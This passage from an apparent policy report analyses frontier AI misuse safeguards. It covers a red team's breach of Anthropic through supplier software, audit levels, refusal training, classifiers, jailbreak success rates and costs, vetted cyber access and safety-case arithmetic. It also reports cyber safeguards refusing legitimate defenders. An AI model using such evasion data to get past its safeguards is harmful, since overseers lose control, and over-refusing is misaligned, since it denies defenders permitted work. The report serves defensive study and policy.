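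The two companies disagree about how much this matters. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), citing a Washington Post article, reports that Cathedral describes a serious mismatch between new methods of attack and the defences around some of America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications, had not fully followed the programme's rules, and had not disclosed everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its data access to the absolute minimum, in line with good security research practice.

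Cathedral and Anthropic each have an interest in their own version of events. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the government, and has raised $160 million. Anthropic needs customers and officials to trust it with dangerous technology. The Washington Post asked Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, to review the draft. He concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem, that software from outside suppliers is a difficult risk for every company, and that Anthropic could have managed that risk better.

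*Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said the researchers had spent several days trying to breach its own software directly, without success. This is partly to Anthropic's credit. But a red team told to attack only that software would have reported a clean result while the route through the suppliers stayed open. The failed attempts provide a good deal of evidence about the security of the software the researchers attacked, but almost none about the rest of the company.

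The case is also a rare public test of Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic said the monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. Readers can't tell from "some" how much the monitoring missed. A same-day response is fast enough to interrupt most of the transfers in the earlier calculations about capped weights, but it would have been too slow to protect a few pages of Slack messages.

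The intrusion gives little direct evidence about the defences around the weights. Neither company reports that the researchers reached the weights, and researchers who deliberately limit what they access cannot show how much further a thief would have got. The Slack messages are a more immediate concern, because discussions of advanced models could reveal valuable research methods.

凤凰网 also reports that an Anthropic employee who resigned publicly in September had criticised the company for relying on conventional commercial software. An auditor who interviewed staff might have heard this complaint a month before Cathedral demonstrated the problem.

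### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes audits that would cover a whole organisation, including its suppliers' access, its internal models and how its managers make safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole company. An auditor who had checked only Anthropic's own software could have made that mistake.

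The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits by how much confidence they justify. The lowest level is an audit of a particular system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

| Level | Access and scope | Confidence | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, mostly about a particular system | Limited by how far the company's information is accurate | The best current practice; recommended baseline for frontier AI |
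| AAL-2 | More non-public information and a wider view of the company's risks | Depends less on the company's statements | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Extends towards all relevant systems, processes and risks | Takes fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The deepest access of the four | Can rule out deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

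An AAL-1 auditor checking the cap on outgoing data might read the company's description of the cap and the company's test results. At AAL-2, the auditor might choose which servers to inspect, interview the engineers and run a transfer test. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to rule out the possibility that the company had prepared those servers for the visit and kept another copy of the weights elsewhere. Attestation might eventually help with that, but only if it covered all of the company's relevant machines and the company could not tamper with the chips.

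RAND's security levels (SLs) describe how strong a company's defences are, while an assurance level (AAL) describes how sure an auditor can be about them. A thorough AAL-2 audit could find that a company is only at SL2, and a company with SL4 defences might have had only an AAL-1 audit. A regulator who wants strong security that others can confirm would have to specify both levels.

Brundage and colleagues note that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes its models and software. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Auditors could review slow-changing matters such as management in depth at intervals, while software would continuously monitor faster-changing ones, such as a server's settings. A major release or a serious incident would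 prompt an extra review. For instance, if Anthropic had held an audit finding that its suppliers' software was secure, that finding should have lapsed on the day Cathedral got in.

Since AAL-3 and AAL-4 are still research goals, an outsider today has to accept some risk that a company is hiding something. That risk is tolerable for checking whether a developer encrypts its backups, but harder to accept if a government wants to know whether a company is secretly running a model far beyond its published thresholds. The same paper recommends funding the missing technology and having the leading companies try the higher levels in early pilots.

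### Secrecy

Openness about defences can help attackers, because a published map of a company's network would save them weeks of work. But if a company publishes nothing, outsiders have to trust its claims without being able to check them.

Some defences work almost as well when attackers know about them. Good encryption methods are public, and experts trust them partly because so many people have tried and failed to break them. Only the keys have to stay secret. The same is largely true of a hardware cap on outgoing data, since a thief who knows the limit still cannot send data faster. Other defences depend on secrecy. Fake copies of the weights, which Anthropic planned to plant as traps, stop working once an intruder knows which ones are fake, and an intruder who knows an alarm's threshold can stay just below it. A company has good reason to withhold these details and any flaw it has not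 yet fixed.

The usual compromise is to give different readers different amounts of information. Under the EU's Code, the AI Office receives each company's unredacted framework within five business days of the company confirming it, and the AI Act's confidentiality rules apply. Brundage and colleagues suggest that executives, boards and in some cases regulators see the full audit report, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could also analyse documents that are too sensitive to share and give the auditors only its conclusions, though the auditors would need a reason to trust that system. Companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, possible buyers and penetration testers on similar terms.

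These arrangements create new targets. An auditor's file listing the unrepaired weaknesses of five AI companies might be more useful to a foreign intelligence service than any one company's own records. The auditors would therefore need security comparable to that of the companies they examine, and so would a regulator that collected the full reports.

Members of the public have to rely on a summary, and a company can write one that contains almost nothing. Without helping a thief much, the company could include much more than most certificates do: which attackers it planned for, who tested the defences and for how long, what the testers were not allowed to attack, how many serious weaknesses they found, and how many the company has since repaired. The list of exclusions is especially useful because it would show whether a clean result covered the suppliers' software or only the company's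 own.

The dispute over Cathedral shows how much still depends on those details. Cathedral told the software suppliers about the flaws but, for security reasons, did not name the suppliers publicly. Chowdhary notes that the specific flaws are also unpublished and that nobody has independently settled which account is right. Withholding the flaws was sensible, at least until the suppliers had repaired them. Anthropic has since said that it switched the affected software back on only after the suppliers confirmed their repairs. An independent reviewer could therefore now compare Cathedral's records with Anthropic's logs and publish how far the researchers got without giving future intruders much help.

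## Which safeguards limit misuse of a released model, and how well do they hold?

Someone who cannot steal a model may still open an account and ask it for help with an attack. The Frontier Model Forum's report on frontier mitigations divides protections against misuse into five types. A developer can limit what the model knows, train it to refuse harmful requests, screen its conversations, control who may use it, and help society prepare for attacks. Companies usually combine several because an attacker can find a way around any one of them.

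### Refusal training

A developer can start by removing dangerous documents from the training data. But facts about pathogens that help people make weapons also help them make vaccines, and a model may infer the missing facts from harmless material. Developers have also tried to remove knowledge after training, but a little further training can often restore it. They therefore rely more on later safeguards.

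Refusal training comes after a model has learned to predict text. The developer first trains the model to imitate examples of good answers, including refusals. Then people, or another AI model applying written principles, compare pairs of answers, and further training rewards the preferred kind. The model should then help a student with chemistry homework but decline to explain how to build a bomb.

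Training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights, so an unusual request may still draw it out. If the developer trains harder against such requests, the model may start refusing ordinary medical questions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests this layer alone, with the production classifiers switched off. Other AI models wrote the test prompts, with instructions to defeat earlier versions of GPT. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra is less likely to have simply learned the attacks. But the older models were bound to do badly on prompts designed to defeat them, so comparing Astra with them overstates the progress.

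Even a high refusal rate gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying. At Astra's 91.5 percent refusal rate in cyber jailbreak tests, each attempt would have an 8.5 percent chance of success. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59 percent

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI's other safeguards would stop some of them. But if a company relied on refusals alone, an attacker who kept trying would have a good chance of succeeding.

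### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A classifier estimates how likely text is to be harmful, and the system blocks the text if the estimate exceeds a set limit. An input classifier checks the user's request, while an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model before it finishes.

The simplest way to build a classifier for harmful text is to ask an ordinary language model whether the text is harmful. This takes little preparation but becomes slow and expensive when millions of people use the service. A developer can instead train a smaller model for this task, which costs more at the start but less per conversation.

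The cheapest option is a linear probe, which reuses the numbers, called activations, that the main model calculates while it writes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Developers generally have to retrain the probe for each new model, though this can be quick.

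Every design requires someone to choose a limit, and a lower limit catches more attackers but also blocks more innocent users. Human reviewers can judge ambiguous cases better than software, but they are slow, and users may not want a stranger reading their conversations.

### Monitoring, bans and identity checks

A classifier that checks one conversation at a time can miss a pattern that appears only over several weeks. Developers therefore also keep logs and look for suspicious behaviour across an account's history. OpenAI now uses more context when it monitors high-risk users, and Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from them.

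The company can then respond in proportion to the danger. It can block an answer, end the session, ask a person to review the account, ban the user or, in severe cases, contact the police. In the example above, banning each account after three refusals would reduce the attacker's chance of success from 59 percent to 23 percent.

An attacker who could open ten accounts, however, would get 30 attempts and a 93 percent chance of success, so a rule that required bans but no identity checks would do little against a determined person. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers consider robust identity checks for users who get a version with fewer restrictions, partly to stop people from opening several accounts. That recommendation doesn't cover most users of the public version.

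### Anthropic's classifier experiments

Anthropic's classifiers have some of the most detailed published test results. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original system. Anthropic's researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used it to generate many artificial examples. They then trained one classifier on inputs and another on outputs. The system held up well over thousands of hours of red-teaming, but it refused 0.38 percent of real traffic and added 23 percent to computing costs, which limited its practical use.

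Cunningham and colleagues, all of Anthropic, tested a rebuilt version of that system and three successors. They focused mainly on universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the dangerous requests in a subject. These are much more useful to an attacker than a trick that works on a single question, because the attacker can reuse or share them.

The red-teamers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of criteria. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as the answer from a model without safeguards. An attack that produced harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

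| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier evaluates an answer together with the request that led to it, because some answers look harmless out of context. The two-stage system saves money by screening all traffic with a cheap classifier and sending only about 10 percent to a more accurate one. In the production version, a linear probe does the screening and passes on about 5.5 percent.

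Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours testing the production version. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, but no jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in half the detail an unguarded model gives. They had found four such jailbreaks against the rebuilt 2025 design, after an average of 27 hours each.

If the rebuilt design added 23 percent to computing costs, as the original did, the production version would add only about 0.8 percent. Wrongful refusals are also rare. Anthropic ran the production version alongside real traffic for a month from December 2025, and it flagged 500 requests per million. Some of those flags were presumably correct. Developers can no longer argue very convincingly that good classifiers for weapons questions are too expensive or too annoying for users.

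It is less certain that the production version is harder to break than its predecessors. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12 percent chance of one or none. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. Expert red-teamers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort, so the programme's results probably understate what the best attackers can do.

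A jailbreak can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of very difficult science questions. Its accuracy was normally 74.2 percent, but it fell to 49 percent under one attack and 32.3 percent under another. The gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less, so a regulator should not count on this loss.

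### How long experts need to find a jailbreak

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards in partnership with the leading companies. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The answers they got were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

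Jailbreaks have become much harder to find for some models. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier one with a publicly known method. The later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

Two models are too few to establish a trend, and biological misuse is one of the areas that companies defend best. AISI broke some other recent systems with basic, widely available jailbreaks. It also found that a model's general ability explained less than 10 percent of the variation in how well it resisted attack. Robustness depended mostly on how much work the developer put into defences, so regulators cannot expect safeguards to improve just because models become more capable.

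In July 2026, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI measured these differences between companies by running the same attacks on four leading models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers split known jailbreaks into 67 components and recombined them, choosing 1,000 combinations at random and 500 with expert guidance. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, which covered cyberattacks and several types of weapon.

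| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost for Grok fell to $24 for cyberattacks alone. The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so a beginner would need more time or money.

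The zero success rates are good results, but many jailbreaks could remain undiscovered. When 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 0.3 percent. The toolkit can produce more than 100 million combinations, so that rate would mean at least 300,000 working jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues also left out the often more powerful methods that adapt to the model's replies.

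AISI's testers had more success against GPT-5.6. They found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before its launch, some within hours, according to the security website Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and apparently left the model's abilities intact. In June, before FAR.AI's test, a cyber jailbreak also led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5.

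Timm and colleagues propose a minimum standard that requires models to resist common attacks that other developers already defend against effectively. A developer whose model failed would have neglected available protections, though a model that passed could still be insecure. A legal minimum of this kind could do more good than further improvements at the company with the best defences, because someone refused by Claude can try Grok instead.

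### Repair after a jailbreak

Testers keep finding jailbreaks, so developers also need to fix them quickly. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, and it continues the search while the model is in use. When someone reports a jailbreak, staff reproduce it, change the safeguards and test them again. For Astra, OpenAI has a round-the-clock response team and is working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

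Fixing a jailbreak quickly limits misuse because people share jailbreaks. If people use one 100 times a day, fixing it after two days instead of thirty reduces the number of uses from 3,000 to 200. A regulator could reasonably set a deadline for fixes, as long as the developer hosts the model and can still change it.

A quick repair may not stop similar attacks. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks AISI had reported on GPT-5.6, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar methods. A repair deadline would therefore work better with a requirement to test variations of the original attack.

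### Cyber requests that could serve attack or defence

A hospital's security engineer might ask Heron to find a flaw in the hospital's login page and write a program that proves someone could exploit it. A criminal planning to break into the hospital's systems could send the same request. Misuse is easier to recognize with biological weapons, because few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed help in making one. AISI suggests that this is partly why companies have defended better against biological misuse.

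If 1,000 people a day ask Heron for this kind of help, 10 of them might be criminals and the rest defenders. A classifier that blocks 90 percent of the criminals and 5 percent of the defenders would stop 9 criminals and miss one, but it would also block about 50 defenders. Roughly five out of six people it blocks would be innocent.

Those assumptions are generous, because a classifier cannot tell two identical requests apart. To do so, the company would need to know who is asking and whether they have permission to test the system.

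Cyber safeguards have so far hindered legitimate work while remaining possible to bypass. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than the company ultimately wants, and might interrupt work that has no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

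OpenAI had a good argument for tolerating some of the risk with GPT-5.6. It said its tests suggested the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so broad access would help defenders more than attackers. It also warned that this advantage might shrink as models improved. Unrestricted access is much harder to justify for Astra, which was released about two months after GPT-5.6's wider launch and can build complete attacks on well-protected software by itself.

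### Vetted access for defenders

Vetted access lets a company keep strict safeguards on the public version of a model and give approved defenders a less restricted one. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August 2026, as the company announced in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

The Blue tier gave users GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level cyber filters, for work such as analysing malware and checking repairs. The model kept its refusal training, so it could still refuse some requests, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. The Red tier added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work, for more advanced research and for confirming that attackers could exploit a flaw.

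The Next Web reports that members must verify their identity, secure their accounts, accept monitoring, keep to approved uses and sign legal statements. These conditions address the two most obvious dangers, that an approved user is dishonest or that a criminal takes over an honest user's account. However, the Frontier Model Forum notes that detailed monitoring may be unsuitable for defenders who work with classified information, and suggests access controls that protect their privacy instead.

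Small organisations may struggle to get approval, and a rural hospital probably has nobody who could use an advanced hacking model anyway. OpenAI's partner programme is a partial solution. It lets approved security companies use GPT-5.5 in the products and services they sell (Axios, *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*, 2026), so the hospital could benefit from the model by hiring one of them.

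The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* explains that Anthropic divides access between two versions of the same model. The public gets Claude Fable, which has safeguards, while trusted organisations can use Claude Mythos, which does not. Anthropic's programme for defenders is called Glasswing.

OpenAI said GPT-5.6-Cyber had identified more than 400 vulnerabilities in the core of a well-known operating system and three critical ones in a popular database, according to SecurityBrief UK. It also found a serious flaw in Google's Chrome browser, which Google has fixed. OpenAI said it was working with partners and open-source maintainers to disclose and fix the others.

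Attackers with a similar model may find the same flaws as defenders before anyone repairs them. Vetted access is therefore most useful when defenders also get help writing, testing and installing repairs. A regulator that judged these programmes only by how many flaws they found would not know whether anyone had repaired those flaws.

### Customer checks along the supply chain

Currently, each AI company decides whom to trust with its most dangerous capabilities. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for governments to expand "Know Your Customer" rules, which resemble the checks a bank makes before opening an account. The rules would cover companies at several points in the supply chain, including those that rent out computing power and those that offer models.

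Under the proposal, a provider would identify anyone who obtains enough computing power to train or run a frontier model, or special access to high-risk capabilities. It would find out who ultimately controls that access, since a criminal could hide behind a company registered in somebody else's name. It would also watch for signs that the customer was misusing the service or evading the checks, or had lost control of the account. Microsoft wants countries to agree on common minimum rules, so that a customer who fails a check in one country cannot get access in another.

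Checks on computing power could catch people whom a model's own safeguards don't detect. Someone who has stolen a model's weights still needs chips to run the model, and may have to rent them.

The most serious objection concerns privacy. A provider would hold each customer's identity documents and a record of what they did, and a thief could steal both. Security researchers would be particularly exposed, because their records might describe unfixed flaws. Governments could reduce this danger by limiting how long providers keep records and requiring them to store identity documents separately from activity records.

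Customer checks would also cost money, and a large cloud company such as Microsoft could absorb the expense more easily than a small competitor. Microsoft therefore has a commercial interest in the outcome, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong. The burden depends largely on how many customers the rules cover. Checking every chatbot user would be expensive and intrusive, but far fewer people rent thousands of chips or need a model with its cyber filters removed.

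The other difficulty is that legitimate users may be refused access. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may have no employer to vouch for them, and a researcher in a poorer country may lack the documents a provider expects. Rules could require providers to accept other evidence, such as a recommendation from a recognised security organisation, and to let applicants appeal against a refusal.

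Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, suggest a more extensive scheme in which public bodies would assign every AI system to one of three tiers. Anyone could use simple educational models anonymously. More capable models could require registration and identity checks, and only vetted organisations could use the most capable ones, for approved purposes. This would protect anonymous use of weak models, but it would also deny the best models to the general public, who now use them mostly for harmless work.

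Microsoft's narrower approach looks more reasonable because it focuses checks on customers who could do unusual damage. But it still depends on the safeguards on everyone else's accounts. If a $58 jailbreak gives an ordinary account the same dangerous help that an approved defender receives, criminals can skip the approval process.

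## How much evidence is enough to call a mitigation adequate?

Heron's developer could defend its jailbreak filter on four grounds: the filter exists, no rival has a better one, very few attackers will get past it, and criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. Each defence relies on a different standard of adequacy, and a filter can meet one and fail another.

### Rival standards

Under the simplest standard, a mitigation is adequate if it is on a list of controls and the developer has installed it. Developers know in advance what to do, and a regulator can quickly check whether they have done it. Lists work best where engineers already know which controls are effective, as with encryption. But a mitigation can meet this standard and still be nearly useless.

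A second standard compares the mitigation with the state of the art. This standard rises as the industry's methods improve, but it doesn't account for how dangerous a particular model is. The best filter available may be too weak for a very dangerous model and a waste of money for a harmless one. The EU's Code makes some allowance for this by letting a signatory use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the systemic risk that way (Samwald et al.).

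The third standard requires the residual risk to be below a stated level. This is closest to what the public cares about, and it lets engineers combine safeguards however they like. A mediocre filter might be adequate if the company bans attackers quickly. But someone has to estimate the risk, and a company that is eager to launch can choose assumptions that lower the estimate.

Under the fourth standard, a mitigation is adequate if the model adds little to existing risks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) supports this approach on the grounds that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that people can already get cheaply elsewhere. It would require the most intensive testing, outside audits and monitoring for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below them. This approach avoids restrictions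 that inconvenience users without stopping anyone dangerous. But the framework acknowledges that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

Without a fixed baseline like OpenAI's, small additions can also accumulate. Ten successive increases of 10 percent would multiply the risk by 2.6.

The Code uses all four standards. It lists security controls, refers to the state of the art throughout, and requires signatories to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Appendix 2.2 adds a relative test, which reduces the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must not create materially different risk scenarios, score higher on relevant benchmarks by more than a negligible margin, or have any known difference that could materially increase the risk.

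One weakness of the relative test is that a model on the market before the Code's publication can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment. The signatory must know the older model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable, but these conditions are much less demanding than testing the model.

### Risk tiers and the safety margin in Measure 4.1

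Measure 4.1 of the Code governs how a signatory decides that a risk is acceptable. The capability tiers that the signatory sets for each compulsory risk must be measurable and may include an estimate of the risk itself. Heron's threshold of a 30-point gain in an intrusion test would qualify, unlike a tier defined only as "dangerous at hacking."

At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so that the company always has a further warning point. For example, OpenAI's Astra reached the top cyber level of the company's voluntary framework, so OpenAI would need a higher tier in the framework it uses for the Code.

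The company must then justify its claim that using these tiers keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Safeguards don't usually move a model to a lower tier, because the model still has the same ability, so the justification must explain why the mitigations at the model's current tier are enough.

The Code also requires a safety margin that accounts for three kinds of uncertainty. The model may improve after the assessment, for instance when someone connects it to better tools. The assessment may be wrong, perhaps because testers failed to draw out the model's full abilities. And attackers may get around the mitigations or switch them off. The Code suggests checking how accurate similar assessments have been, which is a sensible way to choose a margin, but it sets no minimum.

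### Testing whether a safeguard works under Appendix 3.3

Under Appendix 3.3, the more a company's decision depends on a safeguard, the more broadly and deeply the company must test it. A brief test of Heron's filter might be enough if Heron would be acceptable even without it, but the company needs a much more thorough test if only the filter stops criminals from using Heron's hacking abilities.

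The company must consider whether the safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has circumvented, disabled or subverted it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change. For Heron's filter, engineers could test the first by sending it thousands of known harmful requests. The red team's successful jailbreak after 30 hours is evidence for the second, as any jailbreaks for sale online would be. The company must forecast the third, because a filter that works on launch day will face far more attackers over the following year.

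Appendix 3.2 also requires testers to be at least as good at getting results from the model as the attackers the company is worried about. A test by two junior employees over a weekend would therefore be weak evidence that a filter could stop professional criminals.

### From evidence to a safety case

A company needs some way to connect this evidence to a decision. One method is the safety case, in which the company starts with a claim about safety, breaks it into smaller claims that people can check, and gives evidence for each. The UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

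Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two forms of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the ability to help much with an attack. Once a model has dangerous abilities, the developer has to argue instead that its mitigations control them. Heron needs the second form because it gave novices so much help in the intrusion test.

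The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives developers a five-step process for collecting the evidence:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and what the developer is assuming.
2. Describe the safeguards, including those that keep attackers out and those that maintain the others over time.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards work, with third parties either doing some of the testing or checking the results.
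4. Plan regular reassessments, since people will invent new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so.

The process does not specify how much evidence would justify a launch, such as how many hours of failed attacks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes an answer for a hypothetical AI assistant by converting the red team's results into an estimate of harm and comparing that estimate with a limit.

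### The example safety case, step by step

The main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm per year. The developer can set this limit at the risk a model without safeguards would pose if its capability were at a lower, tolerable level.

The next step is the threat model, which describes who might cause the harm and how. Clymer and colleagues choose a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on an attempt. The developer must show that this is the only important route to the harm. Experts then write requests that such a person would probably make. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

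A red team then tries to get useful answers to those requests. The developer hires contractors for their skill at jailbreaking, pays them a bonus for success, and makes sure they own no shares in the company. The contractors have at least the resources of a real novice, including any jailbreaks for sale on black markets. The developer records how long each tester spends on evading the safeguards and how many requests the tester gets answered.

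Account bans need separate treatment, because banning the testers would leave them little time to find jailbreaks. The developer lets them continue but adds time to their scores whenever the system would have banned them. A different team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account.

The developer now has to estimate how much harm the delay prevents. Clymer and colleagues use this formula for the yearly risk:

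R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage from a success, *p(t)* is the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds, and *f(t)* is the distribution of time spent across attackers. The integral is therefore the average attacker's chance of success. The developer calculates *R* with the safeguarded model and again with no model, and the difference is the risk the model adds.

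Safeguards reduce *p(t)* by using up the attacker's time. Suppose a novice with an unguarded model needs 30 days to reach a 1 percent chance of success, and the red team's results suggest that evading the safeguards would take another 60. The novice now needs 90 days. If only 5 percent of the people who would have spent 30 days are willing to spend 90, the safeguards stop the other 95 percent.

The last part of the case covers the period after launch. The red team keeps searching for jailbreaks, and the developer promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month of learning that the risk is on course to exceed the limit. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, Clymer and colleagues found that the risk took three months to exceed the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so responding within a month was fast enough. A one-month response would be far too slow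 for an attack that takes a few days.

The Code lists other reasons to reopen a company's justification, including extra training, new tools, a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, and research that casts doubt on the original tests.

### A worked estimate of residual risk

Suppose 200 people a year attempt a serious attack, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of success without Heron. They would succeed 0.2 times a year on average, or about once every five years. If an unguarded Heron raises each person's chance to 1 percent, the average rises to 2 successes a year:

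added successes = 200 × (0.01 − 0.001) = 1.8 a year

A safeguard that stops 95 percent of the 1.8 added successes expected each year leaves 0.09 a year (1.8 × 0.05), or about one every 11 years. If a widely shared jailbreak lets half of the 1.8 through, that rises to 0.9 a year.

With a limit of 0.1 added successes a year, Heron passes while the safeguard holds but reaches nine times the limit if the jailbreak works all year. If the risk is spread evenly over time, a jailbreak that works for one month raises the yearly figure to about 0.16, which is still above the limit, while one that works for two days raises it to only 0.094, which is below it. A short-lived jailbreak could matter less than these figures suggest, because a real attack may take months to prepare.

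The same safeguard can pass one standard and fail another. Heron's added risk of 0.09 successes a year is just under the absolute limit, but it raises the existing risk of 0.2 by 45 percent, which few people would call "little". If criminals could already download another model that gave the same help, the existing risk would be 2 successes a year, and Heron could pass the marginal test with no safeguards.

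Small changes to the assumptions also matter:

| Assumptions | Added successes a year |
|---|---|
| 200 attackers, 1% chance with unguarded model, 95% stopped | 0.09 |
| Safeguard stops 90% | 0.18 |
| Unguarded model raises the chance to 3% | 0.29 |
| 2,000 attackers | 0.9 |
| Shared jailbreak lets half through all year | 0.9 |

Of these inputs, developers can measure the safeguard's effect best because red teams can test it directly. Experiments with novices can partly measure how much the unguarded model helps, but they use a mock network or a simulated laboratory in place of a real attack.

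Nobody can reliably count the would-be attackers, since most of them never tell anyone or never start. Estimates of the damage from a successful attack and the time people would be willing to spend on one are also largely guesses. Clymer and colleagues take these inputs from expert surveys and call the result "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". In the table, a tenfold error in the number of attackers distorts the estimate as much as the shared jailbreak does.

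The calculation is still useful, because people who disagree about the conclusion can find the number they disagree about. It also lets a developer test its margin. If Heron's developer thinks its estimate could be five times too low, it should aim for 0.02 rather than accept 0.09. Clymer and colleagues also warn against very cautious guesses, since a method that keeps raising false alarms would burden companies for no benefit.

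### Why two layers may be little better than one

Suppose Heron's refusal training and its output classifier each miss 10 percent of harmful requests. If they fail independently, both miss:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1 percent

If two layers each miss 10 percent of requests and fail on exactly the same ones, the second layer adds nothing. In the worked example, that leaves 0.18 added successes a year, which is above the limit. If the layers fail independently, only 1 percent of requests get past both, which leaves 0.018 added successes a year and is below the limit. Testing each layer alone can't show which case applies.

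Some overlap is likely. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had programmers independently write software to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People with similar training tend to make similar mistakes in the same difficult parts of a problem. In a later experiment, code written by twelve AI models showed the same pattern.

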